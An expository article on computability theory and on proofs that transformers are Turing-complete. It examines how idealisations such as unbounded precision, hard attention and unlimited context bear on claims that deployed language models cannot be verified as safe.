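# When computability impossibility results bear on finite, deployed neural networks

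## Turing machines, undecidable questions and transformers

Computability theory studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. Its best-known results show that some precisely stated yes-or-no questions about computer programs cannot be answered correctly in every case by any algorithm. Since 2019, researchers have proved that transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, can in an idealised form compute anything that any computer can. Some writers on AI safety combine these results and conclude that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe. This conclusion seems odd at first, because the theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, while a deployed language model has a fixed size, runs on chips with a fixed amount of memory and reads a limited stretch of text at a time. Whether the theorems apply to such a model depends on their assumptions,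 which take some definitions to explain.

### The Turing machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, set out to define precisely the kind of procedure a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper. The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", is to find a general method for telling which statements of formal logic have a proof, and Turing showed that no such method exists. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. The machine reads one square at a time and follows a finite table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move by one square, and the next state for each combination of current state and visible symbol. For example, a machine can print 0101… forever using two rules: in state A, write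 0, move right and go to state B; in state B, write 1, move right and go to state A.

Every part of a Turing machine is finite except the tape. At any moment the machine has used only finitely many squares, but no limit on that number is set in advance. Without the tape, the machine is a finite automaton, which has finitely many states and no other memory.

The definition of a computable function places no limit on time either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, memory and time are both unlimited so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because one of them ran out. This strengthens negative results, because if a machine with unlimited memory and time cannot answer a question, no real computer can. But in the theorems below, the questions are also about Turing machines, and giving those machines unlimited memory makes the theorems apply to fewer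 real things.

Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, so they use "program", "algorithm" and "Turing machine" interchangeably. Turing also constructed a universal machine. Given the rule table of any other machine at the start of its tape, it computes what that other machine would have computed. Its own rules never change, so what it computes depends on what is written on the tape. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, the class contains a system that computes that function on inputs of every length.

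### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, given the text of any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever on that input. It is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm always halts with the right answer.

To prove this, suppose a program H takes the text of any program P and any input w, and always stops with a correct answer to whether P halts on w. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H's answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts only if H's answer was "runs for ever", and runs for ever only if H's answer was "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

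Turing's own version concerned printing rather than halting. He proved, among other things, that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. This version is arguably more relevant for anyone worried about AI systems, because asking whether a system will ever produce a particular harmful output has the same form.

Undecidability is a property of an infinite set of questions taken together. Whether one particular program halts on one particular input is a single yes-or-no question, so either the algorithm that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" gets it right. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable rules out an algorithm that answers correctly for every program and input.

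### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the undecidability of halting is typical of semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. A property is semantic if any two programs that halt on the same inputs, with the same outputs, either both have it or both lack it. "Returns the square of its input" is semantic, but "contains fewer than a thousand lines" and "halts within a hundred steps on input 0" are not, because programs of different lengths and speeds can compute the same function.

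In its modern form, the theorem is that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, then no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always halt with the right answer to whether that program has the property.

To prove it, suppose there were such an algorithm, and use it to solve the halting problem. Start with a program that runs for ever on every input, and assume that it lacks S. (If it has S, run the same argument on the property of lacking S.) Since some programs have S, pick one and call it Q. Now take any program M and any input w for which one would like to know whether M halts on w. Write a new program T, which on input x does two things in order:

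1. It runs M on w and throws away the result.
2. It runs Q on x and returns what Q returns.

If M halts on w, T always reaches the second step, so it computes exactly what Q computes and has S. If M never halts on w, T never gets past the first step, so it runs forever on every input and lacks S. So T has S exactly when M halts on w. T only has to be written down, not run. Given its text, the supposed algorithm for S would answer the halting question, which is impossible.

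For a safety example, let S be the property "outputs the launch code on some input", and let Q be a one-line program that outputs the launch code on every input. Then T, which runs M on w and then runs Q, outputs the launch code if and only if M halts on w. M can be any program, including one that searches for a counterexample to an open conjecture in arithmetic and stops when it finds one. A perfect detector of programs that can output the launch code would therefore settle the conjecture.

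Rice stated the result for sets of numbers, treating a program as a way of listing the set of values it outputs, and added two remarks that later users tend to omit. The first concedes that "there will exist special methods for particular functions." In the second, Rice showed that questions about the set of values a program outputs remain undecidable even when only programs sure to halt on every input are allowed, or only the much narrower class of primitive recursive functions. A program that always halts still accepts infinitely many inputs, so they cannot all be checked. The property that matters for deployed networks is therefore finiteness, which is different from being sure to halt.

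### Questions where only a "yes" can be confirmed

Some undecidable problems can still be partly solved. Running a program for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will. The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* distinguish a decision method, which always halts, from a recognition method, which returns "yes" whenever that is the right answer but may run forever when it is not. A problem that has a recognition method is called semi-decidable.

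"Outputs the launch code on some input" is of this kind. We can run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If the program ever outputs the code, this search will find it. No method can confirm the reassuring property, "never outputs the launch code", for every program that has it. If such a method existed, we could run it alongside the search for the code. One of the two would have to succeed, so the question would be decidable, which it is not.

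For some questions about Turing machines, no general method can confirm either a yes or a no answer. Theorems in Rice's paper imply that one such question is whether a machine outputs infinitely many different values.

### Decidable but too expensive

A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. Trial division finds the factors of any whole number, so factoring is decidable, but the work roughly doubles with every binary digit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a 60-digit binary numeral can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A problem is intractable if an algorithm can solve it in principle, but only with resources that grow beyond any practical means.

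Complexity theorists sort decidable problems into classes by how the cost grows with n, the length of the input. Five of them matter for the verification of neural networks:

- P holds the problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³.
- NP holds those where every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, although finding the certificate may be hard. An example is whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true.
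- PSPACE holds those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.
- NEXPTIME is the analogue of NP in which the certificate and the time for checking it may grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ.
- EXPSPACE holds those solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

Each class contains the ones before it. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most researchers believe they do. NP is provably smaller than NEXPTIME, and PSPACE is provably smaller than EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. An EXPSPACE-complete problem is therefore among the hardest in EXPSPACE.

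Even so, an EXPSPACE-complete problem has an algorithm that always halts with the right answer, though it may need more memory than anyone could build. No algorithm can do this for every case of an undecidable problem, even with unlimited time and memory. Writers who slide from "intractable" to "undecidable" are therefore replacing a claim about the resources an algorithm needs with a claim that no such algorithm exists.

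Applying these classes to a single object raises a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an algorithm's complexity by its worst case over all inputs of a given length, and the classes describe how that worst case grows with length. A problem in a hard class can therefore have many easy instances. A problem with only finitely many instances is trivially in P, because a large enough table of answers solves it, even if nobody is able to compile the table.

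### How a transformer produces text

Most of the systems at issue are decoder-only transformers, networks that take in text and assign a probability to each possible next piece. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a 2024 survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, gives the definitions that most of the theory relies on.

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a finite vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. It then adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's position in the sequence. The original transformer computed this encoding with sines and cosines. Theorists often prefer simpler functions of the position i, such as i itself, 1/i or 1/i².

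The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, each with two main parts. The characteristic part is attention, which lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. For each position the network computes three new vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i with the key at each position j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum, after division by a constant, is the score of j. In a decoder, only positions up to and including i take part. A function named softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

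weight of j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all positions in view)

The output of attention at position i is the weighted average of the values, using these weights. Suppose three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position with the highest score gets most of the weight, but the others still contribute. A real layer does this several times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and adds the results to the layer's input at that position.

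The other part of the layer is a small feed-forward network. It processes each position separately, applying a linear map, replacing negative numbers with zero, and then applying another linear map. Most implementations also rescale the vectors. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a last softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The surrounding software uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until it picks a special end symbol.

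Training sets the network's weights, which stay constant in ordinary use. The text is the only thing carried from one step to the next that affects the next prediction.

A transformer's single pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is trivial or very hard, which limits what the network can work out before it must commit to a token. Letting it write intermediate results first, a practice known as chain of thought, helps because the written steps become input to later passes and so serve as working memory. Strobl and colleagues report that such steps vastly increase what a transformer can compute. Cadilhac (2025) explains in *Computability and Transformers* that transformers that classify an input in one evaluation stay within small classes of problems defined by circuits, while transformers that may generate tokens for an unbounded number of steps are Turing-complete.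 The text then serves as the Turing machine's tape, except that the model can only write at the end and never erase.

### Four assumptions

The proofs behind that last statement idealise the network to varying degrees, and one idealisation concerns numerical precision. A real number, or even a fraction, can hold any amount of information in its digits, so a network with unlimited precision can store something like a tape in a single number. Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits. Theorists often compromise with log precision, which lets the number of bits grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. The difference between fixed and log precision matters because an even average over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at fixed precision once n is large enough.

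Another idealisation is unbounded context. Every deployed model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can read in one pass. Strobl and colleagues defend ignoring this limit in theoretical work. With a maximum length, every set of strings is finite, and many of the theory's distinctions disappear. Windows also keep growing, and some of the theoretical limits appear in practice at modest lengths. In experiments they cite, transformers failed to learn to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, even for strings of 2 to 50 symbols. These are good reasons to study the unbounded case, but each deployed model still has a finite window.

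Many proofs also replace softmax with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position or positions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 1, 0 and 0. In a tie, depending on the definition, the tied positions share the weight equally or the leftmost gets all of it. Hard attention lets a construction fetch the content of one exact position, as a Turing machine reads one square, whereas softmax in exact arithmetic always mixes in a little content from every other position. The importance of this difference is less clear than with the other two, since some researchers have argued that hard attention with equal sharing is a fair approximation of how trained transformers behave.

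The remaining assumption, that the program is arbitrary, comes from the undecidability theorems themselves and is easy to miss. The proof of Rice's theorem needs a program T for every M and every w, so the set of programs in question has to contain all of them. An engineer who wants to know whether one model with constant weights is safe is asking about a single system. Constant weights alone do not rule out undecidability, however, because a universal Turing machine also has constant rules and takes arbitrary programs as inputs. Whether the theorems apply to the model therefore depends largely on how long its inputs may be and how many steps it may take.

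## How a transformer is proved Turing-complete

To prove that a class of networks is Turing-complete, a theorist takes an arbitrary Turing machine and sets a network's weights by hand so that the network imitates the machine step by step. The machine's rule table is easy to imitate because it is finite. The tape is harder, since it can grow without limit while the network has a fixed number of parts. The classic proof for recurrent networks stores the tape's contents in the digits of a number, while the main proofs for transformers store them in the text the model generates.

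### A stack inside one number

In a recurrent network, the values of all the units at one moment determine their values at the next. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used units that each compute a weighted sum of the other units' values and apply a function σ to it. This function turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged. All weights and values are fractions, with no limit on the number of digits.

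The proof first replaces the Turing machine's tape with two stacks. A stack is a list that one can read or change only at the top. One stack holds everything to the left of the machine's head and the other holds everything to the right, with the nearest squares on top. Moving the head means taking a symbol off one stack and putting one on the other.

Each stack of bits becomes a single number q. If the bits from the top down are w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, then

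q = (2w₁ + 1)/4 + (2w₂ + 1)/4² + (2w₃ + 1)/4³ + …

In base 4, this writes each bit 0 as the digit 1 and each bit 1 as the digit 3. The number 0 stands for an empty stack. The network can then work the stack by arithmetic:

- σ(4q − 2) is the top bit.
- σ(4q) is 1 if the stack holds anything and 0 if it is empty.
- q/4 + b/2 + 1/4 is the new value of q after pushing a bit b onto the top.
- 4q − 2b − 1 is the new value of q after removing a top bit b.

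A stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from the top down is encoded as q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2 = 23/16, which σ cuts to 1. Removing that bit gives 4q − 3 = 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for 0, 1. Reading again gives 7/4 − 2 = −1/4, which σ raises to 0.

The base-4 code lets a unit with fixed weights read the top bit, because q is below 1/2 when that bit is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1. Plain binary leaves no such gap. The binary fractions 0.1 and 0.0111…1 have different top bits but can be arbitrarily close together, and the unit's output cannot jump from 0 to 1 across an arbitrarily small gap. The base-4 code needs two binary digits of q for every bit on the stack, twice as many as plain binary. For example, 55/64 is 0.110111 in binary, which is six digits for three bits, and a stack of a million bits needs two million digits.

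A network of 1,058 such units is enough to imitate a universal Turing machine. Questions about these networks can therefore be undecidable. For example, according to Siegelmann and Sontag, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a given unit ever takes the value 0. They add that this question becomes decidable if every unit outputs only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states. In *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Siegelmann (1993) showed exactly how a network's power depends on the kind of number used for its weights. Networks with whole-number weights recognise exactly the sets of strings that finite automata do, and networks with fractional weights have the power of Turing machines. With arbitrary real weights, a network can recognise any set of strings, including undecidable ones, because the infinite digits of one real number can encode an infinite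 table of answers.

### A log of the machine's actions

A transformer carries only its text from one step to the next, so a proof that it is Turing-complete needs another place for the tape. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave the first proof, and *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) set it out in full.

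Their transformer generates one token for each step of the Turing machine. It never writes out the tape. The tokens form a log of what the machine did, and to find out what is on a square, the network looks up the most recent log entry that wrote there. If there is no such entry, the square still holds its original input symbol or a blank. The work for each new token goes roughly as follows:

1. A feed-forward network applies the rule table to the current state and symbol. This yields the next state, the symbol to write and the move, which is +1 for right and −1 for left.
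2. An attention layer gives every earlier step equal weight and so computes the average of all the moves. The average times the number of steps is the square that the head is now on.
3. Another attention layer finds the latest log entry for that square and copies the symbol from it.

The proof needs unusual positional encodings because of the second step. Attention can average but not add, so the network obtains the head's position divided by the number of steps so far, and that divisor differs between log entries. The encoding of position i contains i, 1/i and 1/i², which is enough to compare entries despite their different divisors. Pérez and colleagues show that without any positional information, their transformer responds only to the proportions of the symbols in its input, so it gives the same output for aabb as for aaabbb.

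Their network needs only four layers, one of which belongs to an encoder, a separate component that reads the input. Today's language models mostly lack an encoder. A chapter of 2024 course notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Transformers with intermediate steps*, adapts the proof to decoder-only models and traces a small machine on the input 11. The squares of the tape are numbered from 0. Each token lists the state the machine has just entered, the symbol it has just written and the move it has just made:

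| | Token | Head is now on | Symbol there | Source of the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (q1, blank, +1) | square 1 | 1 | the input |
| 2 | (q2, x, +1) | square 2 | blank | never written |
| 3 | (q4, blank, −1) | square 1 | x | token 2 |
| 4 | (q4, x, −1) | square 0 | blank | token 1 |
| 5 | (q1, blank, +1) | square 1 | x | token 4 |

The machine has erased the first 1, replaced the second with an x, met the blank beyond the input and turned back. Token 3 is the first that requires a real lookup. The moves so far are +1, +1 and −1, so the head is on square 1. Token 2 was the last to write on that square, and it wrote an x. When the machine reads an x in state q4, its rule is to leave the x in place and keep moving left, which gives token 4. After token 5 the machine accepts its input.

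Pérez and colleagues stressed in 2019 that the transformer needs no external memory to be Turing-complete. This is true only if the generated text counts as part of the transformer, and that text grows by one token with every step of the simulated Turing machine.

### Where the proof uses hard attention

The lookup only works if attention can single out one entry. At token 5 the head is on square 1, and tokens 1 to 5 wrote on squares 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The course notes score an entry that wrote on square p, when the head is on square h, as p × (2h − p), which is highest when p equals h. With h = 1, the five scores are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Three kinds of attention turn this row into weights as follows, leaving aside the prompt and the start-up tokens:

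| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Average hard | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unique hard, leftmost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of hard attention differ only in how they treat the tie between tokens 2 and 4. The machine needs the latest write, token 4, but neither kind puts all its weight there. The notes therefore add to each score a small bonus that grows with position but never exceeds one half, so an entry for the wrong square can't outscore an entry for the right one. The scores become about 0.22, 1.28, 0.33, 1.39 and 0.44, and both kinds of hard attention now put all their weight on token 4.

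Softmax gives token 4 a weight of only 0.34, so about two thirds of what the network retrieves comes from other entries. The right entry's share shrinks as the log grows, and would be less than one per cent if a thousand entries recorded writes on neighbouring squares. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would sharpen the weights, but a long enough log would blur them again.

The proof by Pérez and colleagues needs hard attention only for two lookups, which copy a given input symbol from the encoder and find the last write to the current square. The averaging that locates the head does not need it, because softmax also gives equal weights when all the scores are equal.

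Hard attention also lets the proof work with very small differences between scores. In the second lookup, the original construction guarantees a gap of only 1/(3(i + 1)²) between the scores of right and wrong squares at step i. After a thousand steps, that is about three parts in ten million. The arithmetic must be precise enough to register the gap, so the proof assumes fractions of arbitrary precision and fails at fixed precision, as Pérez and colleagues point out. However, it needs much less precision than the recurrent network, because the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a million steps, each value needs a modest multiple of 20 bits, whereas the stack encoding could need two million digits.

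According to the course notes, every scheme that theorists had proposed for the lookup used hard attention and changed the standard transformer in at least one other way. Some changed how the network computes scores, and others added components to the positional encoding or rescaled only selected parts of a vector.

### A proof with softmax

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention. It avoided the lookup by imitating a different kind of machine, the counter machine, which has a finite rule table and a few counters that each hold a whole number. The machine can add to a counter, subtract from it and test whether it is zero. Counter machines can compute everything that Turing machines can, though often far more slowly.

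To imitate a counter machine, a transformer only has to count. Each generated token stands for the rule the machine has just applied, so the current value of a counter follows from how often each rule appears in the text. One example in the paper checks whether a string contains an even number of a's. The counter starts at the number of a's, and a rule T subtracts 2 while the counter is above zero. On aaaa, the model writes T twice and then accepts, because 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. On aaa, the count goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the model rejects. The order of the tokens does not matter, so nearly even attention over the whole text is enough.

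With counting alone, the construction can answer any computable question about inputs made of a single repeated letter, but it cannot recognise palindromes, for example. To cover all inputs, Jiang and colleagues add a relative positional encoding, a bonus to the attention score that depends on the two positions involved. The model first pads its text with dummy tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes where one letter occurs in the input. It then does the same for the next letter and stores the resulting numbers in its counters.

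This replaces hard attention with other assumptions:

- The network multiplies its attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the text so far. A lead of s in the score then becomes a factor of nˢ in the weight, which can outgrow n competitors.
- Some units in the feed-forward networks jump from 0 to 1 exactly at a threshold, so that the network can compare large counts without error. Ordinary units can imitate this as closely as one likes up to any fixed length, but not for all lengths at once.
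- The network does not round its attention scores.
- For general inputs, the positional encoding depends on the binary digits of a position. The additive encodings that the paper cites from practice depend on the distance between two positions.

For an input of 50 symbols, the padding must also bring the text to at least 2⁵¹ tokens, more than two quadrillion, before the main computation begins. This does not undermine the theorem, which sets no limit on steps. The proof shows that, at least in principle, Turing-completeness does not depend on hard attention. However, it keeps the other idealisations and reveals little about what a softmax model could do within a realistic number of tokens.

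### What a limited number of steps can do

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it may generate before it answers. They assumed log precision and let this limit grow with the input length n.

Earlier work had shown that a transformer with no intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows, their size grows only polynomially, and their gates can take majority votes. If certain standard conjectures hold, such a transformer cannot simulate an arbitrary finite automaton or determine whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

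An allowance proportional to log n adds little, since the transformer can still solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with working memory proportional to log n. With an allowance proportional to n, it can simulate every finite automaton. If the allowance can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The proofs of what these transformers can do assume average hard attention and, much as before, construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine at one token per step. Instead of special positional encodings, they use normalisation, the rescaling of vectors that most transformers already perform. At step i, averaging gives h/i, where h is the position of the tape head. If the network puts h/i and 1/i side by side and rescales the pair to a fixed length, the divisor i cancels, and the network can compare positions computed at different steps.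 This requires rescaling a chosen part of the vector, whereas standard models rescale all of it. The proofs of what the transformers cannot do need neither this change nor hard attention, so the upper limits also cover softmax models with log precision.

These results show that Turing-completeness depends on having no limit on the number of steps. With a polynomial limit, a transformer always halts, and whatever it computes is in P, well within the decidable problems. Merrill and Sabharwal add that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably intractable in practice.

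### One transformer for every program

The proofs so far build a new transformer for each Turing machine, with the machine's rule table in the weights. But a language model uses one set of weights for every task, and the prompt specifies the task. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a theorem that fits this practice better. It shows that there is a single transformer of finite size such that, for every computable function, some prompt makes the transformer compute that function on inputs of any length.

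Their prompts are programs in a very small language. A program works on two tapes, A and B, that hold only 0s and 1s. Its instructions move the head on either tape one square left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the bit under a head, or halt. A jump can go any distance, and a separate token for each distance would require infinitely many tokens, so the prompt spells out the distance by repeating a plus or minus sign. Altogether, 23 tokens are enough. As in the earlier proofs, the transformer executes the program by generating a log of its actions, from which it can reconstruct the tapes.

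This transformer simulates a Turing machine with little overhead, since a computation that takes the machine t steps takes the transformer a number of tokens at most proportional to t log t. Like Pérez and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues assume average hard attention and exact arithmetic. The required precision grows with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the number of steps, which is one reason critics say such proofs concern a family of models rather than a single one.

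This idealised transformer is a counterpart of the universal Turing machine. Its weights are fixed, like the machine's rules, and the prompt contains the program. No algorithm can determine, for every prompt, whether the transformer will ever stop generating, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

### Suitable weights exist, but training may not find them

All of these theorems establish that weights with a certain power exist, and the proofs construct them by hand. The theorems don't cover the weights of a network trained on text. Qiu and colleagues' transformer follows every program exactly because they built it as an interpreter for their 23 tokens. A trained language model of the same shape or larger might follow short programs well but lose track of its position in long ones, which wouldn't contradict the theorem. So anyone who cites these proofs to call a particular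 deployed model Turing-complete is also assuming that its weights implement something like the construction.

The researchers who proved these results mostly acknowledge their limits. Pérez and colleagues write that Turing-completeness "does not ensure the ability to actually learn algorithms in practice". They also cite the observation that the original transformer does poorly on inputs longer than those it was trained on, as one would expect if it had learned something less general than an algorithm.

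Jiang and colleagues go furthest towards closing the gap, by proving that an idealised learner would find suitable weights. For each length i, this learner considers the transformers that generate the right steps on all inputs up to length i, and chooses one by a criterion that favours small and simple transformers. Beyond some value of i, its choice is correct on inputs of every length. However, engineers use gradient-based training, not this learner. The required value of i also depends on the problem, and the theorem does not give its size.

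To test ordinary training, they trained transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, including recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols and the test inputs up to 300. When each number was written as a row of identical letters, accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent at all lengths. With binary numbers and the relative positional encoding, it was 100 per cent. Without that encoding, the models got between 64 and 95 per cent right at the lengths they had trained on, and almost nothing right at longer lengths.

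So training can find weights that still work at three times the training length, if the architecture suits the task and the training data show the steps of a suitable counter machine. This is encouraging evidence that these five tasks can be learned, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training on text produces a universal machine, which would have to execute any program correctly for any number of steps.

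## What finite numerical precision takes away

The proofs of Turing-completeness let the numbers inside a network have as many digits as they need. Pérez and colleagues acknowledged this in their first paper and argued briefly that their transformer stops being Turing-complete if its numbers have a fixed length. At fixed precision, all weights and intermediate results come from one finite set of values, and the network rounds the result of each operation back into that set. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) defines fixed precision so that neither the set nor the rounding rule depends on input length. A 16-bit format, for example, has at most 65,536 values however long the input is.

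### Positions that share a code

At fixed precision, a positional encoding can take only finitely many values, although there are infinitely many positions. The encoding is added to each token's embedding, so a transformer that uses it is equivalent to one without positional encodings that reads a larger alphabet. If the encoding can take 100 values, for example, the letter a becomes 100 letters, a₁ to a₁₀₀. Pérez and colleagues had already shown that a transformer without positional encodings responds only to the proportions of the symbols in its input, which is not enough for Turing-completeness.

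For example, a finite automaton with three states can recognise strings in which all the a's come before all the b's. Since there are only finitely many position codes, two positions must share one, say positions 3 and 40. If a string has a's at positions 1 to 20 and b's at positions 21 to 50, swapping the letters at positions 3 and 40 breaks the rule but leaves exactly the same symbols of the enlarged alphabet. The transformer therefore gives both strings the same answer and is wrong about one of them.

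This argument rounds the positional encodings and treats all other arithmetic as exact. It also relies on an encoder in which every position attends to every other. A decoder, where no position attends to later ones, has some information about order even without positional encodings. Later work had to address both limitations.

### How soon the digits run out

The stack encoding for recurrent networks uses two binary digits per symbol, so a 16-bit number with all its digits after the point holds eight symbols. Pushing a ninth moves every digit two places to the right, and the symbol at the bottom of the stack is lost. If that symbol was a 1, rounding to the nearest value also adds 1 to the last remaining digit, which corrupts the symbol above it. The number can represent only 511 different stacks, including the empty one. A machine with two of these stacks and a finite rule table is therefore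 a finite automaton, and using 64 bits only raises the limit to 32 symbols per stack.

In the transformer proof by Pérez and colleagues, the encoding of position i contains the fraction 1/i. The bfloat16 format, which is common in AI, stores numbers with eight significant bits, so its values between 1/256 and 1/128 are 1/32,768 apart. The gap between 1/i and 1/(i + 1) is smaller than this spacing from i = 181 on. The first neighbouring positions to share a value are 190 and 191, whose fractions both round to 172/32,768. Between positions 32,768 and 65,536, about 256 positions share each value. The encoding also contains i itself, but this distinguishes positions only up to 256, because 257 rounds to 256.

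*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that a lookup can fail even sooner. The chain-of-thought proof by Merrill and Sabharwal represents square h of the tape by the vector (h, 1, −h, −1), scaled to length 1. With exact arithmetic, the attention score of two such vectors is highest when they represent the same square. The vector for square 7 begins 0.7, 0.1, and the one for square 6 begins 0.697, 0.116. In bfloat16, both first entries round to 0.699, so the larger second entry gives square 6 the higher score. When the head is on square 7, the network therefore reads the symbol from square 6. This error first occurs at square 61 with 32-bit numbers and at square 7,875 with 64-bit numbers.

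### Precision that grows with the input

Many theorists avoid such failures by assuming log precision, which lets the number of bits grow with log n for an input of n tokens while the weights stay the same. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) considered fixed precision too weak a model because it cannot represent uniform attention over long inputs. Uniform attention gives each position a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once it is less than half the smallest positive number in the format. They proved that with p bits, at most 2^(2^p) positions can have a weight above zero, and that uniform attention vanishes if p is below log log n (with logarithms to base 2). Without uniform attention, a network loses its basic means of counting or taking a majority vote over a long text.

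Precision needs to grow only very slowly to prevent this, since log log n is 5 for four billion tokens and 6 for 18 quintillion. Precision of log n is also enough to store a position or a count up to n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes log n as a common choice and gives another reason for it. With constant precision, transformers stay within AC⁰, a class of problems for circuits of constant depth without majority gates, even if they can first write a number of steps proportional to log n. The theory then no longer distinguishes well between different kinds of transformer.

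Even with log precision, a single pass has limited power. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that any text classification a log-precision transformer computes in one pass can be expressed by a single sentence of logic. The sentence may refer to some position, every position, or at least half of all positions, as in "at least half of the letters are b".

Log precision also does not describe a single model. A chip that calculates in 16 bits uses 16 bits for every input, so a log-precision transformer corresponds to a scaling family, a series of different models whose precision, size or window grows with the input. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, stress the difference between two claims that researchers have both called Turing-completeness. The first is that for every length there is a transformer that handles inputs up to that length, and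 the second is that one transformer handles inputs of all lengths. The first can be true even if every transformer in the series fails beyond some length.

### What fixed precision can recognise in a single pass

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies exactly which sets of strings a fixed-precision transformer can recognise in a single pass. The transformer uses softmax, has no positional encodings and lets each position attend only to earlier ones. It can recognise a set of strings if and only if a formula in a small temporal logic describes that set. The formulas are built from statements about which letter is at a position, using "and", "not" and an operator meaning "this was true at some earlier position".

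This logic can express "the string contains an a and, somewhere after it, a b". It cannot express "the string ends in b", because it cannot single out the nearest earlier position. It also cannot express that the number of b's is even, that the string consists of ab repeated, or that the string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Finite automata can check all of these except the last. The logic corresponds to finite automata that never return to a state after leaving it, so in a single pass this transformer is weaker than finite automata in general. Adding positional encodings extends the logic only with statements about the positions themselves, for example that a position is odd.

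Vanishing attention weights are a problem even for the phrase "at some earlier position", and Li and Cotterell needed two layers to implement it. Suppose that attention can cover only one position before its weights round to zero, and that a statement S is true at positions 1, 3 and 5:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is true here | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| First layer: S was true earlier | no | yes | yes | no | no |
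| Both rows above are "yes" | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second layer: the row above was "yes" earlier | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Either layer's output is "yes" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first layer attends evenly to all earlier positions where S is true. At position 4 there are two of these, so the weights become zero and the layer wrongly outputs "no". The third row marks positions where S is true and the first layer still outputs "yes". There are never more of these than attention can cover, so the second layer finds them reliably. The last row is correct at every position, and the method works for strings of any length.

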